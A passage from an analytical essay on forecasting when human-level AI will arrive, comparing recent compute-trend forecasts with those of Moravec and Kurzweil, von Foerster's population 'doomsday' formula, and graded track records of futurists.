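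Another possible cause of the acceleration is growth in compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers this experimental compute a likely driver. If that's right, the speedup depends on Anthropic continuing to buy chips at an unusual rate, and forecasters who attribute it to AI's own work will overestimate further acceleration.

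These objections weaken the case for a feedback loop more than the case for earlier dates, because a company that has doubled its pace for any lasting reason will reach a fixed threshold sooner. If nostalgebraist is right, the straight-line forecast could still be about right, but the full model's February date would lose most of its support.

Cotra now works at METR, though not on this investigation, and her current reading of the evidence is far from her 2020 median. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she judged that Anthropic had probably crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the earlier rate with AI as the plausible cause. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Critics mainly dispute whether it will compound.

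Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting but thought many of the revisions were overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described a fast internal pace. He warned that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can change the date dramatically, and METR's range of 1.3x to 3x is wide enough to allow such differences.

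The AI Futures Project also forecast what would follow automated research, giving a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR's findings don't help predict the step from automated research to this broader ability. People who expect that step to take longer usually think AI will lack data or experience outside AI research, and faster progress at Anthropic on well-specified tasks doesn't show otherwise. In the AI Futures Model, better AI researchers lead fairly directly to AI that is better at everything else, so an earlier date for automated research also makes the date for surpassing experts earlier.

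## Earlier forecasts that extended one or two trends

Decades before Bio Anchors, several people used the falling price of computers to forecast when human-level AI would arrive. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did so in the most detail and revised his numbers repeatedly from 1974 onward. He estimated how much computing the brain does, extended the historical trend in computing power per dollar, and calculated the year in which a machine at a chosen price would match the brain.

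### Moravec's brain estimate and his $1,000 machine

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) based his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain on the retina, because people had already programmed computers to do a similar job. He estimated that the retina processes about ten images a second, each of a million points. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point, so matching the retina takes 10 × 10⁶ × 100, or 10⁹, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger by volume, so he estimated that matching it takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

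Moravec checked this against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten Garry Kasparov at chess the year before. At chess, Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because Moravec gave no separate evidence for that fraction.

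Moravec thought human-like machines would make economic sense only once they were cheaper than people, say when their "brains" cost about $1,000. In 1990, $1,000 bought 10⁶ instructions per second, and a human-like machine would need 10⁸ times as many. Closing that gap takes just under 27 doublings, so the forecast date depends on how long each doubling takes.

| Computing per dollar doubles every | A $1,000 machine matches the brain in |
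|---|---:|
| 12 months | 2017 |
| 18 months | 2030 |
| 24 months | 2043 |

In his data, computer capacity doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. He expected suitable machines in the 2020s and full human brainpower in home computers before 2030. Here too, the growth rate affects the date more than the estimate of the brain's capacity does. If doubling takes 18 months, a tenfold error in that estimate moves the date by only five years.

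Moravec's earlier dates differ largely because he had other machines in mind, as the history in Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) makes clear.

| Time of estimate | Brain, operations per second | Machine | Expected arrival |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A project on the scale of Apollo, linking a million chips | In about 10 years |
| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, given the effort of a weapons laboratory | In about 20 years |
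| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | By about 2030 |

Yudkowsky reports the forecast in Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* differently, as strong AI around 2010, when supercomputers would reach 10¹³ operations per second. That date is for a far more expensive machine. The hardware forecast was good, but human-level AI didn't follow. Yudkowsky says supercomputers reached that speed in 2008. According to Moravec, several had passed it by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech did it for about $6 million by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers.

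Moravec could reply that those machines weren't available for robotics. He blamed the slow progress of AI before 1990 on the same problem. General computing power grew about 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs were stuck at roughly 10⁶ instructions per second because the field spent its budgets on ever cheaper machines. This explanation is reasonable, but it undermines his forecast. If AI researchers went thirty years without getting more computing power as it became cheaper, a forecaster can't predict when AI will arrive from the price trend alone, and also has to predict how much people will spend.

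In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whether Moravec's argument implied that the field should fire most of its researchers and give supercomputers to the rest. Moravec answered with a toy model in which the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations reach human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with machines costing $10 million a year have enough computing power in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then.

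Hanson replied that the model still needed a production function, a formula for how much progress a given number of researchers makes with a given amount of computing. Without one, if adding researchers never became less efficient, the best plan would be to stop research until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people that day. Davidson's and Kwa's models include such a function, although Kwa had to guess its parameters.

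Hanson also doubted that progress in every area of AI tracked hardware. Chess, speech and vision had improved with faster machines, but many AI researchers had avoided those subjects because computing power limited progress in them, and had worked instead on problems that seemed to need more knowledge. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but thought computing power determined the rate of progress at the time.

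Yudkowsky later made this worry a general objection. The date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how fast people learn to build AI, and how much computing AI needs at each level of that knowledge. Moravec had a graph only for the amount of computing, and Yudkowsky argued that ignorance of either of the other two was enough to invalidate the forecast. The supercomputers of the 2000s support his argument. Cotra, unlike Moravec, tried to estimate all three.

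### Kurzweil's 2029

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same steps with a higher estimate of the brain's computing speed. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed around 2020 and AI to reach human level by 2029. He thought much of the software would come from scanning the brain and copying how it works.

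Kurzweil made a stronger claim about the trend than Moravec did. He argued that better technology speeds up the development of still better technology, so the growth rate itself keeps growing, and he called this the law of accelerating returns. He accepted that any single technology eventually levels off, but argued that another would replace it in time to keep the overall curve rising.

Critics object that Kurzweil relied on the shape of the curve and ignored what engineers knew about its causes. Around 2000, chip companies were briefly beating their industry's planned pace of improvement, but engineers generally expected that to end. They also expected smaller transistors to stop bringing the speed gains they once had. A forecaster who asked them would have put a good deal of probability on slower growth. No $1,000 computer of 2020 came close to 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The language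 models that followed were trained on huge amounts of text instead of being built from brain scans, so if human-level AI arrives by 2029, it will have taken a different route from the one Kurzweil described.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also compared estimates of the brain's computing power with hardware trends in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century.

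### A population curve that reached infinity in 2026

A forecast about human population offers a cleaner test of trend extrapolation, because its date has now passed. In 1960 the cybernetics researcher Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published this formula in the journal *Science*:

**world population in year t = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99**

As *t* approaches 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, the denominator approaches zero and the predicted population grows without limit. The authors fitted the formula's three constants to 24 estimates of world population covering almost two thousand years, with a typical error of about 7%.

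They also theorized that human populations grow differently from those of other animals, which compete as their numbers rise and so grow more slowly. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might find better ways to support itself and grow even faster. In the formula, the growth rate is nearly proportional to the population, and each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. The superexponential curve in the *AI 2027* timeline model works the same way, except that each doubling takes 10% less time instead of 50%.

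The next table compares the formula with actual populations in billions. The figures for 1960 and 1970 are World Bank data from FRED's *Population, Total for World*, and the later ones come from MakeMeChart's *World Population Growth*.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For three decades the world had more people than the formula predicted. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 follow-up in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern writes in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) that population began to fall behind the formula around 1993.

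The growth rate had departed from the trend much earlier. According to Statistics Times' *World population*, it peaked at 2.28% in 1963, three years after the paper came out, and is 0.83% in 2026. Under the formula, it should have kept rising, to 2.7% in 1990 and 3.7% in 2000. The total population stayed near the curve because it changes slowly and because it grew faster in the 1960s than the formula required. Judged by the total alone, the forecast still looked accurate in 1990, about a quarter of a century after the growth rate had started to fall.

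The main cause was that people had fewer children. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that von Foerster hadn't allowed for people choosing to have smaller families. Women now have 2.25 children on average, down from 3.31 in 1990, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. Von Foerster and his coauthors had calculated in 1960 that holding the population steady would require roughly halving the birth rate, and Mapping Ignorance reports that the rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

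"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" claimed that Charlemagne could have used its population formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The forecast seemed to improve with every century of data, but it still failed. A backtest wouldn't have revealed the problem, because past data couldn't show that parents would behave differently once living conditions changed.

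The authors probably didn't expect the world to end on the predicted date. Cohen told Gibbs that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the date had an error of plus or minus five and a half years. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation* that von Foerster expected some form of control to keep the population within bounds. The case is therefore better evidence against trusting a well-fitted curve than against the authors' judgment.

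Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, compares AI forecasts with *The Limits to Growth*, a 1970s report that used a computer simulation to warn of overpopulation and environmental collapse. He thinks charts and simulations gave those warnings a false air of objectivity and do the same for AI forecasts. The comparison shows that a simulation doesn't make its assumptions true, but critics still have to examine an AI model's inputs to find which assumption will fail. The population example suggests checking growth rates and their causes, as well as whether the latest total is near the curve.

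### Is Bio Anchors the same method?

The critics discussed earlier say that Bio Anchors does essentially what past futurists did. The table compares it with the two best-known forecasts by those futurists.

| | Moravec, 1998 | Kurzweil, 1999 | Bio Anchors, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main variables** | Brain's computing power, price of computing | Brain's computing power, price of computing | Training requirement, price of computing, spending, algorithmic progress |
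| **Brain estimate** | 10¹⁴ per second, scaled up from the retina | 2 × 10¹⁶ per second, from neurons, connections and firing rates | 10¹⁵ per second, from Carlsmith's review, raised to 10¹⁶ |
| **Price trend** | Graph of 150 computers since 1900 | Historical graph, with accelerating growth | Halving every 2.5 years, levelling off after six orders of magnitude |
| **Budget** | $1,000 for one machine | $1,000 for one machine | Rising to 1% of the largest economy's GDP for one training run |
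| **Software** | Improves as researchers get faster machines | Comes largely from copying the brain | Cuts the training requirement at a fixed rate |
| **Uncertainty** | No probabilities | No probabilities | Distribution for the requirement, single values for the rates |
| **Date** | 2020s | 2029 | Median of 2052 |

The critics are right that all three forecasts take the same basic approach. Each estimates the computing power of the brain, then extends a price trend to find when that much computing power will be affordable. The brain estimates are also fairly close, since Moravec's and Kurzweil's both fall within the range Carlsmith thought plausible.

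Cotra added two important variables, the cost of training and the size of the budget. Moravec knew that training a program would take much more computing power than running it. He imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times more powerful than a robot's own computer, learning from large amounts of data and passing the results on to the robots. But his date depends only on the price of the machine that runs the finished program, whereas Cotra's depends on the price of producing the program, so the two forecasts can go wrong in different ways.

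Karnofsky argues for trusting the newer forecasts more because of the care that went into them than because of their structure. He cites thousands of hours of work, stated probabilities and training in calibration.

Few of those hours went into algorithmic progress, the input with the largest error. Moravec's older forecasts were also much more careful than the passing remarks by science fiction writers that Karnofsky used for comparison. Moravec had worked on robot vision since the early 1970s, published the data behind his price graph and recalculated his brain estimate at least twice.

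Stated probabilities are a clearer improvement. Moravec and Kurzweil gave dates without odds, so readers can't tell how surprised to be if the dates turn out wrong. Bio Anchors gave transformative AI about an 8% chance by 2030, which readers can compare with what happens. Critics reply that a probability is only as good as the understanding behind it, and that adding one to a guess doesn't make the guess more accurate. This criticism is too harsh on Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement, which is part of the calculation, but it is fair about her growth rates, which had no distributions.

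The case for calibration training is weaker. Forecasters practise on questions whose answers they can soon look up, and nobody has had repeated feedback on forecasts thirty years ahead. Training might have led Cotra to choose a wide range for the time algorithmic progress takes to halve compute requirements, if her model had allowed a range for that input.

Bio Anchors is a more developed version of the older method, but Karnofsky's list of differences doesn't show that its dates should be more accurate.

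### Always thirty years away

Yudkowsky also grouped Bio Anchors with its predecessors because Cotra's median was about thirty years ahead. He cited a half-joking law, named after the writer Charles Platt, that any forecast of strong AI will put it thirty years after the forecast is made. Vernor Vinge had mentioned Platt's observation in a 1993 paper in which he himself predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Yudkowsky therefore suspected that Cotra's median owed more to psychology than to evidence about brains or chips.

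Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for patterns of this kind in 2012, in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They used a collection of 257 statements about the future of AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates. They found little support for another popular suspicion, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age.

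This clustering is a reason to doubt that expertise helped much. If people in 1960, 1980 and 2000 all say "about twenty years", most of them are wrong, and the later ones have learned little from the earlier ones' mistakes. But a cluster doesn't prove that any particular forecast is wrong. If human-level AI arrives around 2030, everyone who said "in twenty years" in 2010 will have been right.

Karnofsky made a similar argument in his reply to Yudkowsky. He doubted that a trend line through past forecasts would lie close to thirty years away. He also pointed out that readers of Bio Anchors had reached different estimates. His own median was 40 years away, while several people he knew had used the report to arrive at 15 or less. He thought "a few decades" had been a good answer for the previous few decades, at least compared with the common view that AI was too remote to think about. By that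 standard, he found even Moravec's 1988 forecast impressive.

Karnofsky's reply is a convincing defence of taking AI seriously. But readers reach different conclusions, which partly supports Yudkowsky because it suggests that those conclusions depend heavily on the readers' own judgment.

A better test of Platt's law is whether forecasters keep postponing their dates as time passes. Moravec and Kurzweil mostly didn't. Moravec's date for an affordable machine stayed at roughly 2020 to 2030 from the mid-1980s until 2004, because faster growth in computing per dollar offset his increased estimate of the brain's computing power. Kurzweil's date of 2029 was thirty years away in 1999, as the law predicts, and is now three years away. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra had moved her own date earlier by 2022, to 2040, which is the opposite of what the law predicts.

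### Why the old dates look better than the newer one

In early 2026 most dates under discussion ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, according to Astral Codex Ten, and several forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. Moravec's 2020s, Kurzweil's 2029 and Bostrom's first third of the century are closer to the early end of that range than Cotra's median of 2052. Oddly, the cruder calculations now look better, although none of these forecasts has been proved right, because human-level AI hasn't arrived.

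Moravec correctly argued that AI improves at about the pace at which researchers get more computing power. Many of his colleagues at the time thought existing computers were fast enough and only new ideas were missing. In his Astral Codex Ten retrospective, Scott Alexander attributes the improvement in AI since 2020 to the computing power of giant data centres.

He was wrong about how researchers would get that power. In 1998 the largest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the brain's computing power, but he thought nobody would use one for AI. He asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He expected AI to wait until computers that powerful were cheap. When Hanson questioned him, he allowed that "Microsoft or someone else" might greatly increase the computing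 power of its researchers, but expected this to speed up progress only somewhat.

Desktop machines at the price he had in mind could not have produced today's AI on their own. If we roughly equate one of his instructions with one FLOP, a $1,000 machine running at 10¹⁴ instructions per second would have needed about 32 years to train GPT-3, which took 10²³ FLOP in 2020. The $1 billion run that Cotra projected for 2025, at 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would have taken the same machine more than 100,000 years.

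His date still looks reasonable because two large errors happened to roughly cancel. He left out the computing needed for training, which made human-level AI look much closer than it was. He also assumed that nobody would pay for more than a cheap machine, which made it look further away. Raising the budget from $1,000 to $1 billion buys as much extra computing as 20 doublings in computing per dollar, which would take 30 years at 18 months per doubling.

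Cotra largely avoided both errors, so nothing comparable offset her low estimate of algorithmic progress. A forecaster can improve most parts of a model and still predict a less accurate date than someone whose errors happen to cancel out, so the accuracy of the older dates is weak evidence for the older method.

Selection also biases this record, because people remember Moravec and Kurzweil partly for dates that now look plausible, while forecasters who used similar reasoning to predict AI by 1990 or 2010 get less attention. Moravec would look much worse if readers judged him only by the supercomputer date in *Mind Children*.

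Spending also affects how far anyone can extend the recent trend. Recht argues that exponential progress requires exponentially growing resources, and that scenarios such as *AI 2027* are "design documents, not forecasts" because they mostly describe what AI companies already want to build. The distinction is less sharp than he suggests, since a well-funded plan is good evidence about the next few years, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens if investors stop paying. Budgets can't grow several-fold a year indefinitely. Once they level off, computing power for AI will grow only about as fast as its price falls, as Moravec expected it to.

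## Graded records of individual futurists

In 2022 the programmer and blogger Dan Luu tried to grade as many predictions as possible by the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. This was a way to avoid judging futurists by the predicted dates people remember best. Luu wanted to learn which forecasting methods had worked, because few people who now make predictions ten to fifty years ahead have a track record to check.

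### Luu's grades

Luu graded each prediction as written, so one that joined several claims with "and" counted as correct only if all of them were true. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, and Luu marked this wrong because only the book-sized ones had arrived. He skipped statements that something "may" happen, since no outcome could prove them false.

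He examined eight futurists from the list, but only three had made enough precise predictions to earn a percentage.

| Futurist | What Luu graded | Right |
|---|---|---:|
| Ray Kurzweil | 59 predictions from a list on Wikipedia | 7% (4 predictions) |
| Patrick Dixon, business writer | 79 predictions from the start of *Futurewise* (1998) | 10% (8 predictions) |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | Roughly the first half of *Visions* (1997) | 3% |

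Kaku's score appears to come from a single prediction that Luu marked half right. Luu says full credit for it would raise the score to 6%, which implies a total of about 17 predictions. Among the other five, Jacque Fresco, Buckminster Fuller and Gerard O'Neill had made few predictions that had come due, and Luu found none of those correct. O'Neill, for instance, had expected many space colonies by about 2010. John Naisbitt's and Alvin Toffler's predictions were mostly too vague to score, although Luu thought Naisbitt's general picture of the future held up fairly well.

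Luu's rule sometimes helped the futurists. Dixon got credit for predicting that software would always have bugs, even though his reason was wrong (he thought programmers would be too busy rewriting their programs for each new chip). He also got credit for predicting that digital cameras would rival film by 2020, although they had done so long before then.

Luu didn't apply the rule evenly. He accepted Kurzweil's prediction that people could talk to their computers in 2009 because it was technically true, though he thought it was wrong in spirit. He rejected a prediction that computers would make their own art and music in 2019 because it was wrong in spirit, though he conceded it might be technically true. Another grader could easily have reversed both decisions. Such cases don't change the overall result much, since even Luu's more generous count gives Kurzweil only 7 out of 62, or 11%.

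### The predictors who did better

Luu had hoped to compare the accurate futurists on the list with the inaccurate ones, but found none that were accurate. So he added some people he remembered as good predictors, and warned that choosing them from memory could bias the comparison.

Steve Yegge, a software engineer, published a list of predictions about computing in 2004, mostly for the next five to ten years. Luu scored him at 4.5 out of 9 as written, or between 7 and 8 if predictions only had to get the general direction right. If all nine had the same independent chance of coming true, any chance from about 25% to 75% would fit a score of 4.5. For Kurzweil's 4 out of 59, the equivalent range is about 3% to 16%. Luck alone probably doesn't explain the gap, but Yegge was predicting smaller changes in his own field over a shorter period. Luu replies that the futurists' shorter-range predictions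 also did far worse than 50%.

The economist Bryan Caplan had reported winning all 23 of his public bets. He mostly bets against people who have made extreme claims, which Luu considers useful but a poor way to learn what the future will look like. Caplan has also been lucky. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 1, 2020, and Britain left a month after that date. Someone who bet every year that transformative AI would not arrive that year would also have a perfect record so far, and would keep it until the year it arrived.

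Luu was most impressed by internal memos that Bill Gates, Nathan Myhrvold and other Microsoft leaders wrote in the 1990s, which became public through the legal case against the company. These leaders foresaw that the web browser could become a more important platform than any operating system, and understood how that could cost Microsoft control of the internet. The memos gave few clear dates, so Luu judged their general vision instead of counting correct predictions. He thought the vision about as accurate as Yegge's and much more ambitious. This test is more forgiving than the one on which Kurzweil scored 7%, although Luu also thought Kurzweil's general vision was far from the world that followed.

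### Six scores for Kurzweil

Many people credit Kurzweil with an accuracy of 86%, a figure from his own review, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010). He counted 147 predictions for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 as entirely correct and 12 as "essentially correct", meaning he expected them to come true within a year or two. He marked 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong.

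Earlier that year he had counted 108 predictions in the same book and judged 102 (94%) correct or nearly so. The science journalist John Rennie discussed that first tally in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* and complained that most of the predictions had so many loopholes that hardly anything could prove them wrong.

Other futurists have graded themselves generously. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, Andy Hines reported judging 66% of his own forecasts correct and another 22% essentially correct. Luu mentions a futurist who gave himself 5 out of 10 for a set of predictions that most commenters on the forum Hacker News scored at 0 or 1.

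Stuart Armstrong, who had studied the dates in AI predictions with Sotala, looked for graders with less at stake. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Nine people sent in 531 ratings, about three for each statement. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. Volunteers on a separate site, Youtopia, rated 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

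Armstrong set out the grading rules in a companion post to *Assessing Kurzweil*. He allowed Kurzweil two extra years but told the volunteers not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous wording. A prediction also had to be clear enough that someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it.

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. Thirty-four people sent in 3,078 ratings, about half of which were "false".

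| Grader | Predictions | What counts as right | Right |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 for 2009 | Correct, or due within a few years | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | Correct, or due within a year or two | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | Rated true or weakly true | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 for 2009 | Rated true or weakly true | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | Rated true or weakly true | 24% |
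| Luu | 59, mostly for 2009 and 2019 | True as written | 7% |

The percentages for Armstrong's volunteers are shares of ratings, not of predictions. The 86% is Kurzweil's grade for his own predictions for 2009, whereas Luu's 7% is for a Wikipedia list on which more than half the predictions concerned 2019. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited that list in support of the 86% claim. The fairest comparison for Luu's 7% is therefore the 24% from Armstrong's second round.

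Kurzweil argues that critics should care less about exact years. He has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass as human in conversation. If one passes in 2033, he says, he will lose the bet but his vision will still have been "essentially correct". That is reasonable when the other side expects it to take centuries, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether to prepare for 2029 or 2033.

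It also matters whether his predictions are early by a fixed number of years or by a number that grows with the length of the forecast. If he is ten years early, most of his predictions for 2019 should be true in 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, they should come true around 2039. Armstrong suggested grading them again in both years. A constant ten-year error is easy to correct, but an error in the pace of change makes longer-range dates much less accurate.

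### One prediction under several rules

Kurzweil's prediction about cables shows how much a grade depends on the grading rules. He wrote that by 2009 cables would be disappearing, and that pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers and the occasional keyboard would communicate wirelessly. He marked this correct because he had written "disappearing", not "disappeared". When Armstrong graded it on his own, he called it weakly true because wireless parts had become more common but his office was still full of cables. Luu marked a shorter version wrong and said that cables hadn't come close to disappearing even in 2022.

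Armstrong's grade of "weakly true" can count as a success or a failure, depending on where the threshold is set. Splitting the prediction into its five parts would change the score again. One reader thought Kurzweil was right about microphones, wrong about displays and mostly wrong about the other three, which comes to about one out of five. Luu would have excluded the prediction if Kurzweil had written that cables *may* disappear.

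Splitting a prediction can also raise a score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers had to grade these as two predictions and marked the first false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore got one out of two, but only because most roads had not changed.

Vague wording causes more trouble. Kurzweil predicted eyeglasses with built-in displays that project images onto the retina. He marked this correct because some such products existed, and pointed out that he hadn't said they would be common. Luu objected that pilots already used head-mounted displays in 1999, so a few specialised uses couldn't count as a successful prediction. Luu has the better argument, because a prediction that is already true when made is not evidence of foresight.

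Graders also have to decide whether unsurprising predictions should count. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that cochlear implants, which restore some hearing to deaf people, would be effective and widely used by 2019. Luu marked this right but noted that their use had only continued its existing slow growth. Armstrong's assessors rated it "true" more often than anything else, but enough of them disagreed that the average fell about halfway between "weakly true" and "cannot decide".

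Armstrong told his assessors to ignore how difficult a prediction was. Under his instructions for the second round, in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, even a prediction that people will breathe oxygen should count as true. He worried that hindsight makes bold ideas look obvious. It is also possible to mistake an obvious idea for a bold one, as Rennie shows with one of Kurzweil's most admired predictions. Kurzweil predicted in 1990 that portable computers would connect people to international information networks. The French government had been giving away terminals for its Minitel online service since 1981, and by 1987 people in France were using almost three million of them.

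Some people defend Kurzweil's low scores by saying his predictions were bold. Luu replies that this would be a good excuse if the correct ones had been bold too, but most of them were safe, such as the prediction that there would be no global economic collapse. Someone who gets 7 of 40 safe predictions right and then adds 22 wild ones that all fail shouldn't get extra credit for the wild ones.

### How to average the ratings

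Luu also objected to how Karnofsky used Armstrong's results for 2019. Armstrong had pooled all the assessors' ratings, 12% of which were "true". Luu argued, correctly, that this isn't the share of predictions that came true. The figure would be 12% if every assessor called the same 12% of the predictions true, but it would also be 12% if only 12% of the assessors called each prediction true and most rejected it.

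Luu preferred to average the ratings for each prediction, with 1 for true and 5 for false, and round to the nearest whole number. Only 3 of the 105 predictions count as true by this method. The standard is demanding, since a prediction that 29 of 34 assessors rate "true" and the other 5 rate "false" averages about 1.6, which rounds to "weakly true".

A reader of Luu's study went back to the data, dropped the nine assessors who had skipped many predictions, and tried several rules.

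| Rule for calling a prediction true | Predictions out of 105 |
|---|---:|
| "True" is the most common rating | 14 |
| The mean rating is below 2 | 8 |
| The median rating is "true" | 6 |
| The mean rating is below 1.5 | 3 |

The reader thought a mean below 1.5 gave too much weight to a few assessors who had misread a prediction or got the facts wrong. The reader also looked through the top 14 predictions in the table and considered 8 of them true, of which perhaps 5 or 6 weren't trivial.

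Luu accused Karnofsky of rounding 3% up to 12%, but the 12% doesn't appear in Karnofsky's post. Karnofsky wrote that 52% of the predictions were flatly false and that false or weakly false ones outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. Those figures also come from adding up ratings, so Luu's objection applies to them. But Luu's own method lowers the number of clearly false predictions as well, to 32 of 105, or about 30%, because averaging moves disputed predictions towards the middle of the scale from both ends.

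Luu also pointed out that some assessors had skipped predictions, so the totals gave some predictions more weight than others. This matters a good deal for Armstrong's first round, in which only one volunteer rated every prediction, but much less for the second, in which 24 of the 34 assessors completed the whole list and supplied about four fifths of the ratings. Karnofsky described Kurzweil's record as somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", which is generous for the twenty-year predictions, though he reported the poor results alongside that description.

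### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky had more faith in the review of three science fiction writers that he commissioned from Arb Research, a consultancy. Its staff spent about eight weeks searching 475 files of essays, books and interviews, roughly a third of the writers' non-fiction, and left out the fiction. They worked with contractors to score hundreds of predictions and offered $5 for each score that a reader persuaded them to change.

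Most of the predictions had no clear date. Arb generally gave these the average time span of the same author's dated predictions, and Karnofsky then kept those with time spans of at least 30 years. He also left out predictions that Arb had scored as ambiguous or near misses. The last column of the table shows the results if those are counted as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's score | Score if ambiguous counts as wrong |
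|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Luu would leave out the truly ambiguous predictions and count the near misses as wrong, so under his rule the scores would fall between the last two columns. All three writers would still score much higher than Kurzweil, Kaku or Dixon.

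Luu attributes some of that remaining gap to what Arb accepted as a prediction. For example, Arb scored a statement that people "may well" use computers to their fullest to foster creativity as unambiguously right. It gave the same score to a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sports, and to a prediction that the effects of pollution will become more apparent. Luu wouldn't have graded the first two, and he usually left out predictions that, like the third, mostly continue an existing trend.

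Arb also rated the predictions for difficulty, and the gaps between the writers are wider on the harder ones. Clarke got 14 of these right and 10 wrong, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, and Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. Karnofsky still preferred Asimov, because many of Clarke's successes amounted to predicting that progress would be unexciting. He was impressed that Asimov had predicted in 1964 that phones in 2014 would have screens for reading documents and looking at photographs. Asimov's score rises to 5 out of 6 if we count only difficult predictions about technology with definite dates, but changing a single grade would then move it by 17 percentage points.

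Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would have conquered it. One of the two was certain to be right, so counting it as a hit would overstate his accuracy.

Karnofsky's case for taking AI forecasts seriously relies partly on this record. Asimov's 44% score depends on which statements Arb picked from his essays and how many of them were easy predictions, so it isn't the probability of any particular event. It can show that a thoughtful person is sometimes right about technology decades ahead, which is useful evidence against the view that nobody ever is.

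### What Luu thinks good predictors do

Luu thinks good predictors understand how the thing they are predicting works. Even someone who gets a trend right can badly misjudge its effects. Dixon, for example, correctly expected phone lines to get cheaper, but wrongly concluded that most households in rich countries would have several by 2005. He also expected rapid growth in mobile phones, which gave people much less reason to want extra lines at home.

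Good predictors also examine their mistakes closely. Yegge thought that readers had graded him too generously, and the Microsoft memos criticise the company's own failures. Kurzweil, by contrast, predicted in 2001 that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2016 he had postponed this to 2029, 18 years after his original deadline. His date for human-level AI has stayed the same, but Luu considers such postponements typical of his predictions. Pessimists can be just as stubborn. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass famines for the 1970s, and when they didn't happen, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

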